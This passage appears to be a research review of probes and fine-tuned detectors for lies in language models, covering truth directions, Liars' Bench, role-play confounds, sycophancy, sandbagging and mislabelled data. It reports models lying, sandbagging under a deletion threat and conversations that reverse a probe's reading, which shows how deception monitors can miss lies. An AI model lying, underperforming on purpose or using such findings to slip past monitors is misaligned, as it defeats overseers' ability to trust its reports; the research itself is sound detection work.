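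x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the average true and false activations, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix. If another domain has the difference δ₂, then after the erasure it becomes

δ₂ − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This is zero only if δ₂ lies along the same line as δ. If every type of truth shifted activations along the same direction, erasing one type would erase them all.

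Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while retrained probes for the other types still classified new examples of their own type almost perfectly. This is good evidence against the strictest one-direction view, which holds that the model represents nothing relevant to truth outside a single direction.

This result could occur even if the types differ only slightly. Suppose one type has the difference δ = (1, 0) and another has δ₂ = (1, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. If the two coordinates vary independently, erasing the first type leaves (0, 0.1) of the second. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group, a probe that uses this remainder is still about 99% accurate. A minor cue peculiar to one dataset could therefore let a probe separate its true statements from its false ones after nearly all of the shared signal has been erased.

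Transfer after the erasure is more informative, because a cue peculiar to one dataset wouldn't transfer to any other. Some retrained probes still worked well on certain domains but failed completely on others, and the pattern depended on which type Ying and colleagues had erased. This suggests that some domains share information that others lack. The shared information could be about truth, but some of it could also come from how the data was made, since Gemini wrote the data for four of the truth types and used the same strategies to make the false statements in each.

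Ying and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the transfer scores. It divides the activation space into separate subspaces, each shared by a particular group of domains, and estimates how much each subspace contributes. The largest contributions came from subspaces shared by three to six domains. They call this mathematical validation of their hypothesis, which overstates the result. The fit penalises a subspace equally whether one domain uses it or six do, so it favours solutions with shared subspaces. It also requires every contribution to be zero or positive, so it can't describe a probe that ranks another domain's answers in reverse.

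How separate the directions are may also depend on the layer. In Ying and colleagues' tests, transfer between FLEED and sycophancy peaked twice in most models, once in the middle layers and once in the late layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and for statements that require counting. The logical statements in FLEED include comparisons as simple as 99 < 100, so harder reasoning might look more distinct from factual truth.

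### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

The spectrum hypothesis is difficult to refute because it can explain almost any pattern of transfer between two domains. Good transfer can be explained by a shared direction, partial transfer by a direction of intermediate generality, and poor transfer by a separate direction for each domain, in which case a pooled probe may still find a general one.

The hypothesis that general and specific directions coexist has passed two tests, but both were fairly easy. It would have counted against the hypothesis if erasing one type of truth had erased all the others, or if pooled training had failed to find a direction that worked everywhere. Neither result was very likely. A small cue specific to one dataset can keep erasing one type of truth from erasing the rest, and a space with thousands of dimensions leaves plenty of room for pooled training to find a direction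 that combines unrelated features.

A researcher could make the test of pooled training harder by reversing the labels in a few domains and retraining the probe. If the probe did just as well, its original success would be weak evidence of a shared representation of truth. The expectation-inverted set is already a partial example, since its labels run opposite to truth and the pooled probe still succeeded. Reversing the labels of a single FLEED type would probably reduce the probe's performance more, because those types transfer so well to one another. That result would support a shared direction for the FLEED types, but not one that also covers sycophancy.

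The hypothesis would also be more informative if it predicted how general a direction will be. Without such a prediction, a developer still has to test whether a detector for fabrication will catch sandbagging. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that transfer varied similarly among datasets about gender and among general language tasks, so a mixture of general and specific directions may be normal for probes on any broad concept. In that case the hypothesis is probably true, but it describes probes more than deception.

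### Before and after post-training

A more specific claim concerns the difference between base and chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is called post-training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four FLEED types other than ethical truth and tested them on the sycophantic set.

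| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions for truth and sycophancy were also more alike in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. A model that no longer represents a flattering answer as false might be less likely to avoid it.

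This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. An AUROC of 0.74 is already weak, so the base models didn't represent sycophancy as an ordinary falsehood either. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. A change in what the models represent shouldn't depend so heavily on how researchers train the probe, although a stronger penalty might make a real change easier to see.

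Training a new probe for each model can also exaggerate the differences between models. Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 system prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the weights, and the AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.08 to 1. When Jayabahu applied one fixed probe to all 14, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1, so most of the apparent variation came from the probes and not from a loss of information in the activations. Part of the gap between base and chat models could have the same cause. Applying each base model's probe to its chat version, and each chat model's probe to its base version, would help to show how much.

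Also, not all chat models show poor transfer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 for transfer from sycophancy to false statements in three models.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues finally tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

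log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a multiple of a truth direction to the layer 15 activations and measured how much this difference changed. They compared one general direction with 14 specific ones from FLEED, the sycophantic set and earlier collections of facts.

The specific directions raised the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the correct answer starts out ten times as probable as the wrong one, the specific directions make it about 10.5 times as probable and the general direction makes it about 9.3 times as probable. The effects were larger when the model was already confident in the correct answer (about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one) and close to zero when it favoured the wrong answer. Steering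 therefore adjusted the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may be good for monitoring but poor for control. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also reports that the directions for detecting deception can differ from those for controlling it. But the choice of questions could explain much of the difference between general and specific directions in Ying and colleagues' results. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and most of the specific directions came from factual statements, so they had an advantage. The general direction also had to fit sycophancy, which is irrelevant to a plain factual question.

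The results for sycophancy support this explanation. The direction specific to sycophancy is as narrow as the others, yet it lowered the difference even more than the general direction did. Directions apparently helped because they matched the questions, not because they were narrow. A fairer test would also steer the model on sycophantic prompts, where the factual directions would lose their advantage. It would include random directions of the same length too, because any disturbance to the activations could produce effects this small.

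Ying and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the general direction may be a combination of specific directions and only the specific ones influence the model's output. This would weaken the case for coexistence, because the general direction would be a product of the probe and not a separate representation in the model. However, the general direction can't be a combination of the specific directions found in this experiment. Stratified INLP removes the general direction before it looks for specific ones, so they are all perpendicular to it, and vectors perpendicular to a direction can't add up to that direction. To test the explanation, a researcher would need to find the specific directions without first removing the general one, then check whether their separate effects on the model's answers add up to the general direction's effect.

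## The case that probes read wording and context rather than deception

On the sceptical view, probes mostly detect proxies for deception, such as a role in the prompt, an instruction to lie or a few words that the lies have in common. If so, how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another shows only whether the two datasets share a cue, not whether the model represents deception along one direction or several.

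### Liars' Bench

In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a test of lie detectors on lies that models wrote themselves. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

One detector they tested is a linear probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, following Zou and colleagues. The table gives its AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, as listed in *The Geometry of Lies*. It omits the seventh dataset, which comes from models trained to answer falsely when a trigger appears.

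| Dataset | What the lie is | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A false claim about the model itself | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | A false claim about the world | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | A false account of a trade | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.41 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.12 |

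The benchmark mainly found that detectors that work on some lies fail on others. Probes of this kind did little better than guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of dangerous knowledge, because nothing in those transcripts shows whether the tested model could have answered correctly.

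In the three datasets where the probe did well, the prompt encourages the model to lie. In the two harm-pressure datasets, the prompt doesn't encourage lying, and the lies come from the model's own reluctance to help. A probe trained on instructions to lie may therefore detect encouragement to lie. Models may also represent encouraged and unprompted lies differently. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

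### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

The score of 0.12 on denials of knowledge matches the reversal in Mistral Small 3.1 that *Beyond Liars' Bench* attributes to an inverted representation. Six types of probe showed the reversal in that model. One of them corrects for polarity, so the "not" in "I do not know" probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

The researchers behind *The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) found a simpler cue. Of the 139 lies Llama told in this dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer. Of the 2,000 honest replies, only 135 do, and the rest mostly say that the model knows. Suppose a detector gives every denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

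(1 + share of lies that are denials − share of honest replies that are denials) / 2 = (1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) / 2 ≈ 0.916

This detector uses no activations and has no information about what the model knows. If it instead scored denials as more honest, its AUROC would be 0.084. A probe could therefore have an AUROC of 0.12 without an inverted representation of lying, just by treating "I do not know" as honest, which it usually is.

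To remove the cue, the researchers kept only replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials for Llama. Lies and honest denials answer different questions, and even a random direction picks up some of that difference, so the researchers compared each detector with 1,000 random directions. On Llama, 2.5% of the random directions scored above 0.733, so a detector has to beat that score, not just 0.5, to be impressive.

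They tested this mainly on persona directions, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for poor transfer. A persona direction is the average activation while a model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. The original version scored 0.593 on Llama's full set of knowledge reports. Adding four characters who falsely deny knowledge and six honest ones raised the score to 0.912. But on identical sentences, the two versions scored 0.715 and 0.721, both within the range that random directions scored.

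The improvement came from detecting denials, whether or not they were honest. At the usual threshold, a direction built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

On a separate set of Llama's lies and honest answers, the extended version of the persona direction still had an AUROC of 0.977. Only 2.5% of directions built from randomly chosen characters exceeded 0.955, so choosing deceptive characters made some difference. But even arbitrary characters can produce a direction that looks like a very good lie detector.

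The researchers also built a direction for knowledge, without using any lies that the model had told. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places. After each question they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, then computed

v = μ(model knows the answer) − μ(nobody can know the answer)

The reply is the same on both sides, so its wording can't affect v. The table compares v with the best of the main persona directions on replies that have the same wording, except that Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.

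| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. On Mistral, one persona direction also beat the random directions, so wording doesn't explain everything that persona directions detect.

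Even the successes may reflect differences between the questions rather than deception. The lies followed answerable questions and the honest denials followed unanswerable ones, and a classifier that used only the text could tell the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time. A second set of questions, in more closely matched pairs, reduced this to 86% and gave almost the same direction.

If the direction does track knowledge, it still isn't a direction for deception. Suppose a model represents whether it knows the answer along one direction and whether its reply is a denial along another:

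| Reply | Knows the answer | Denies knowing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claim to know | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest denial | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False denial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum separates the lie from both honest replies, and a linear probe would find it easily, even though the model in this example has no representation of lying. A successful probe for one kind of lie may therefore be detecting a combination of ordinary features, such as knowledge and denial, that occur together only when the model lies.

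The results for the full dataset are consistent with this. The knowledge direction scored 0.865 on all of Llama's knowledge reports, but 0.349 after the researchers removed the component that responds to denials. Most of the honest replies in the full dataset claim knowledge, so a detector of knowledge alone should give them high scores too.

As another control for models trained to lie, the researchers gave the same transcripts to the original model, before that training. On lies triggered by a greeting, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.943 in the trained Llama and 0.937 in the original. The original model had no trained habit of lying to detect, so nearly all of the score must have come from the text. This control takes little effort, and without it the result would have looked like strong evidence that the direction detected hidden lies.

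### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

Researchers can also reveal that a probe is detecting a proxy by keeping the role or the falsehood and removing the deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with the two Llama 3.3 70B probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios. Every reply was honest in the sense that the model was openly doing what the user had asked.

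In three tests, the probes flagged between 87 and 100% of the model's replies as deceptive. In the first, the user asks for a sarcastic completion of a sentence about the Mona Lisa. In the second, the user proposes a game of "wrong answers only", and the model describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In the third, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

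Both probes raised far fewer false alarms in some other tests, flagging fewer than 36% of replies when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. But when it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-playing probe flagged 96% of replies and the instruction probe only 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false information or the topic of deception, not the intent to deceive. The evidence against intent is strong, since probes flagged a game of wrong answers, which deceives nobody. But none of the three cues explains all the results on its own. The instruction probe rarely flagged the peasant, although he is a role and says false things, and it usually didn't flag a translated lie, although the text is about deception.

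The instruction probe's results also fit quite well with the idea that it responds when the model itself asserts something the model represents as false. This happens in sarcasm, in the game and in the rehearsal. It doesn't happen in translation, because a translator doesn't assert the text, and it might not happen with the peasant, whose errors could count as true from his point of view. If so, the probe would detect known falsehoods reasonably well but deception poorly. The role-playing probe needs a different explanation because it flagged the peasant almost every time.

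Averaging may also explain the translation result. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole reply, and the translations and paraphrases came with honest comments, such as an introduction or a note on tone, which would lower the average. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

### Instructions and conversations that reverse the direction

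If a truth or honesty direction depends on context, changing the context should change how the model represents the same statement. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true or false. The prompt described the model as an honest assistant, an assistant with no mention of honesty, or a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly. Under the dishonest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%.

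They broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same average features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The dishonest prompt produced very different ones, and in Llama the difference appeared between layers 10 and 16 of 32. Some of the features that changed most were active almost only under one of the two instructions.

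Long and colleagues describe these as features associated with deception, but the experiment can't separate deception from the instruction. Every prompt in the dishonest condition contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", and no prompt in the honest condition does. A feature for those words, or for any request to answer incorrectly, would change in the same way. A useful control would be a prompt that asks for the opposite answer as part of an agreed code, so that the model gives the same replies without deceiving anyone. Long and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the features would change the answers.

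Their linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions, which they take as a sign that the model tracks the truth and reverses its answer later. This may be right, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the dishonest instruction, a probe could predict the answer either by detecting the truth and reversing the sign or by detecting the planned answer.

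Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, provide a clearer case, because they kept the probe fixed and changed only what came before the question. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions about basic facts. For each question they inserted both answers and measured

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

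where the sum runs over all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the non-factual answers as more factual. With no earlier conversation, the margin was clearly positive. After a few exchanges in which the user announces "opposite day" and the model gives reversed answers, it became negative, even for questions the conversation had not mentioned.

A probe that reverses when the model plays opposite day probably tracks the answer the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to the facts, and the new probe did not reverse during the game. They then tested it after longer conversations. In one, the model gradually claims to be conscious. In another, it starts by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

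The improved probe still worked on general science questions after both conversations, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general facts and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras.

These changes seem to reflect the role Gemma is playing more than a change in its beliefs. When Gemma processed a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the speaker changed. It changed much less after a science-fiction story, even one about a conscious model. The results were much the same whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted it.

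These results are a problem for the idea that all lies fall on the false side of a general truth direction. A model that has taken on a role during a conversation may assert falsehoods that its activations place on the true side. A supporter could answer that such a model isn't lying, because in that role it no longer represents the statement as false. The direction could then still track lying, but a monitor using it would miss false statements in long conversations. The evidence comes from only a handful of conversations. The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answers.

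### Detectors that are not linear

All of these problems might come from the limits of linear probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, August 2026), fine-tuned language models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. These detectors are much more flexible than linear probes because they can combine their activations in almost any way, so the results don't directly measure directions.

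Researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including lies about facts, sandbagging, sycophancy and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

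Detectors' transfer to other types of lies followed surface similarity more closely than the researchers' categories. A detector trained on claims of being unable to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, and both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Adding more lie types to the training data didn't improve transfer.

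In one example from the study, the prompt in the honest chess transcript describes a strong chess program, while the prompt in the dishonest one threatens the model with deletion if its rating rises too far. A detector could tell the two transcripts apart from the threat alone, without using the move, and so could easily learn to detect the threat rather than deception.

The study is good evidence that poor transfer isn't limited to linear lie detectors. It doesn't show that models lack a general representation of deception, because fine-tuning favors whatever cue reduces the training error fastest. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the cues were easy to find. Much larger models needed no training. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, so the transcripts must have contained enough information to identify most of these lies.

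### Some labelled lies may not be lies

Poor results could also be due to wrong labels. Smith and colleagues argue that many standard examples of deception may not be deception, and several of their cases apply directly to the benchmarks.

In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US president asks whether some classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. This would count as dishonest on the benchmark, but Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher, although the question may have made the scenario seem more artificial.

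A second case comes from an early version of the harm-pressure questions in Liars' Bench. The user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one will help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to reveal this. Kretschmar and colleagues have since changed the dataset, and other models may respond differently.

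A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. In MASK scenarios, by contrast, it almost always dropped its character when they told it to stop role-playing. They infer that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. The convincing game in Liars' Bench uses a similar design.

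Liars' Bench avoids the question of intent by counting as a lie any statement the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that it has the same difficulties. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, so the researcher still has to establish what the model believes when it answers.

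A simple calculation shows how much wrong labels could matter. Suppose a fraction q of the labelled lies are really honest and a perfect detector gives them the same range of scores as other honest replies. Its AUROC would be

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

A perfect detector would score 0.875 if a quarter of the labelled lies were mislabelled. For it to score 0.70 to 0.75, the range Hopkins and colleagues report, 50 to 60% of those labels would have to be wrong. That is possible in some settings. When they had GPT-5 recheck their labels, about 25% changed overall and 46% changed for one form of sycophancy. They used the corrected labels, but on small samples GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator between 60 and 100% of the time, depending on the category.

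Random labelling errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would also have limited the score on familiar lie types, which was 0.95. If many labels are wrong, the errors must be systematic, and the detectors must have learned to predict them from something other than lying, such as a change of context. Random errors also can't bring an AUROC below 0.5, so they don't explain the 0.12 on denials of knowledge.

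Doubtful labels weaken the evidence both for a single deception direction and for several. Probes may transfer poorly because the datasets mix lies with role-play and sincere changes of belief, even if lies have only one direction. Probes may also transfer well between two datasets because both contain role-play, which wouldn't show that lies share a direction.

### An impure direction or none

Defenders of a deception direction can accept most of these findings. A probe that raises false alarms, they reply, may have found a real direction mixed with something else. Suppose a probe's score is

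score = 2 × (reply is deceptive) + 3 × (model is playing a role)

and the threshold, set on ordinary chats, is 1. A harmless rehearsal scores 3, so the probe flags every one. But a deceptive reply in a role scores 5, so among role-playing replies the probe ranks every lie above every honest reply, with an AUROC of 1. If the first weight were 0, rehearsals would still score 3, but so would the lies, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The false-alarm rate is 100% in both cases.

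The stress tests of Gupta and colleagues contained only honest replies, so we can't tell from them which case applies, but they do show that the probes would be impractical as alarms. A similar shift can also make a probe miss lies. At layer 40 of Llama, an instruction-trained probe in *The Geometry of Lies* ranked knowledge reports well (AUROC 0.936) but flagged none of the lies at the threshold set on ordinary requests.

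To tell whether a probe partly tracks deception or tracks only something correlated with it, researchers need to compare lies and honest replies from the same context, preferably in the same words. The few tests of this kind give mixed results. When Llama's denials were worded identically, the same instruction-trained probe scored 0.779, above nearly all random directions, which suggests it detected more than wording. It scored only 0.593 on the wider set of denials, whose wording varied. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes struggled to separate true from false answers by the same character, as would be expected if those probes mainly detected the role.

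Hollinsworth and colleagues report a more encouraging example from their own probes, trained on much more varied data. They gave Qwen3.5 397B a multiple-choice question with a hint from an answer key. In one transcript, the hint matched the answer the model gave without help. In the other, the model followed a wrong hint and argued for it without mentioning the key. They then asked a follow-up question and inserted the reply "Yes.", which was true in the first transcript and a lie in the second. One probe scored the lie above all 197 of this model's honest examples in the test. The reply's wording can't explain this result, since it was the same in both transcripts. But the earlier text differed, so the probe could still have detected that the model had defended a wrong answer.

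## Whether failed transfer rules out a shared direction, and whether pooled training proves one

A probe trained on fabrications can miss sandbagging even if the model represents both along a shared direction, and a probe trained on both can detect both even if they share no direction. The earlier examples with fabrication and concealment showed how this can happen. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers conclude from the first result that the model represents the two differently, while others conclude from the second that the two have something in common. Adding noise and a third type of lie to such an example gives a test that can distinguish a shared direction from separate ones.

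### Two kinds of lie and a third

Suppose honest answers average zero on every axis of activation space, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1 on each axis. Lies of type A shift the average by (3, 0, 1) and lies of type B shift it by (0, 3, 1). Each type has an axis of its own, and the two share a smaller component on the third axis. If a probe has direction w and a type of lie shifts activations by δ, the separation between lies and honest answers is

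s = w·δ / |w|

and the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before.

A difference-of-means probe trained on type A learns the direction (3, 0, 1). On new type A lies, s is 10/√10, or 3.16, and the AUROC is 0.99. On type B, s is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the AUROC is 0.59. The third axis alone separates either type from honesty with an AUROC of 0.76. The probe does worse than that on type B because it gives three times as much weight to the first axis, which adds only noise there.

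Without the shared component, the shifts are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and transfer from A to B falls to 0.50. A probe trained on both types together learns (1.5, 1.5, 0) and still scores 0.93 on each by adding two unrelated features.

Testing on a third type of lie, type C, which is absent from the training data, distinguishes the two cases. Type C produces a shift of 3 along a fourth axis and, if the shared component exists, a shift of 1 along the third axis.

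| Training data | Test data | AUROC with the shared component | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A | B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A and B | A or B | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| A and B | C | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In practice a researcher sees only one of the last two columns, and would read either 0.95 or 0.93 as a success. The last row is more informative because the pooled probe can beat chance on type C only by using something that C shares with A or B.

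Training on more types makes this test more sensitive. If k types each have their own axis and all share the third one, the pooled probe's separation on a new type is

s = 1 / √(1 + 9/k)

With a shared component, the AUROC on the new type rises from 0.62 with two training types to 0.69 with nine and 0.73 with 28, approaching 0.76 as more are added. Without one, it stays at 0.50 regardless of the number of training types, and the pooled probe's score on its own training types falls from 0.93 with two types to 0.66 with 28 because it spreads its weight over more axes. A pooled probe that works on many kinds of lie is therefore better evidence of a shared component than one that works on two, although larger shifts along the separate axes could produce the same result.

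### What can go wrong with the test

An AUROC of 0.62 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 50 lies and 50 honest answers, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random directions can score even higher on real test sets, as they did on Llama's identically worded denials, so they are the right baseline.

The model must also represent the deception type used for testing differently from those used for training, and a different name doesn't guarantee that. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes for evasion, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores to the same replies, so testing an evasion probe on forgery would be hardly harder than testing it on more evasion.

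A more serious problem is that the shared component may be a proxy for deception, such as disobedience. The pooled probe would have an AUROC of 0.62 on type C whether the third axis represented deception or the proxy. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs lies that shift the suspected proxy in the opposite direction. If type C shifted the third axis by −1, the pooled probe's AUROC would be 0.38.

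Von Klinski and colleagues built such a test for obedience. Each prompt contains a sum and an instruction to give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so the correct answer breaks the instruction. A probe they trained on 129,776 replies from DolusChat had an AUROC of 0.03 on this test. Even a very large training set can fail to separate honesty from obedience.

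They trained their own probe on simple facts from only three topics, but in a third of the training data the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The probe scored 1 on the bracket test, as expected, since they chose the training data to break this link. It also scored 0.976 at telling true from false answers placed after the same role-play prompt, though its training data included no such roles. The choice of what to vary seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

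Ying and colleagues' main pooled result came from domains that were also in the training data, so it resembles the third row of the table and can't settle whether there is a shared direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested on new tasks, and accuracy rose with the number of training tasks, as we would expect if the tasks shared a component. Azizian and colleagues' held-out tasks are weaker evidence about lies, because most of the errors there were honest mistakes. The clearest failure to generalize so far came when Anthropic's fine-tuned detectors were tested on new types of lie.

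### Keeping the part of a probe that transfers

In the worked example, a researcher could improve how well the probe trained on type A transfers to type B by discarding the first axis, because the training data also contain the shared component. Retrained on the remaining axes, the probe learns (0, 0, 1), and its AUROC on type B rises from 0.59 to 0.76.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such a component in Llama 3.1 8B. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and on two stages of an insider-trading scenario, the trader's report to a manager and the trader's answer when the manager asks about inside information. They described each activation by its coordinates along 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions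 along which the training activations vary most.

They then searched for a small set of these components on which the role-play probe transferred best. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the test set, retraining the probe on role-play data each time, until no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the test set.

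| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by an AI judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test type itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the manager's follow-up question, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to improve.

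The third row shows that poor transfer doesn't mean the role-play data lacked useful information. It is weaker evidence that the kinds of deception share a representation, because the search used labelled examples of the deception it was supposed to predict, so Yoo and Skapars treat the result as an upper bound. They scored each probe on examples the search had not used, but two datasets could still agree by coincidence.

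Suppose two kinds of lie each shift all 100 components by 0.3, up or down at random. They have nothing systematic in common, and a probe trained on one will on average score about 0.50 on the other. But the two shifts will agree in roughly half of the components. A search that finds 15 of the matching components gives a separation of 0.3 × √15, or 1.16, and an AUROC of 0.79. That score would hold on new examples of the same two kinds, since the agreement is a real property of the two datasets, but the agreement would not extend to a third kind of lie.

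When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full test set, it selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and five components appeared in more than one selection. Three random selections of those sizes would produce about 3.5 such repeats, so the overlap is barely more than expected by chance. If a single shared component were responsible for the transfer, the three selections should have overlapped more.

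They also trained a role-play probe on the components with the most weight in a probe trained on sandbagging, and the role-play probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. Some components apparently separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, which would also explain why the choice of components matters so much.

The judge's selection is better evidence because it used no test data. For each component, an AI model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. The highest rating was 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received it in two separate runs. On the insider-trading report, a probe restricted to these components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search.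 On sandbagging, it closed 25%. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both.

Role-play and insider trading thus seem to share something that one can describe without having seen the second dataset. This could be deception or a broader feature of stories about people under pressure. The evidence for sandbagging is weak, since 0.662 is still a poor score. All of these results come from one layer of one small model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on similar tests with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so the small model's size may partly explain the weak starting point.

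### Twenty-eight families of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead made their training data as varied as they could. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts end in a falsehood. The families include medical exam questions, summaries that contradict their source, how-to instructions with the safety warnings removed, and social deception games such as Werewolf. Other models or fixed templates produced nearly all of the text. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

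A reader can identify the training falsehoods from the transcript or common knowledge. For example, an assistant misstates a document that the user has just pasted in. The same data can be used for different models because nobody has to find out what each model believes. The important question is whether a probe trained on such falsehoods detects lies that a reader can't identify from the text.

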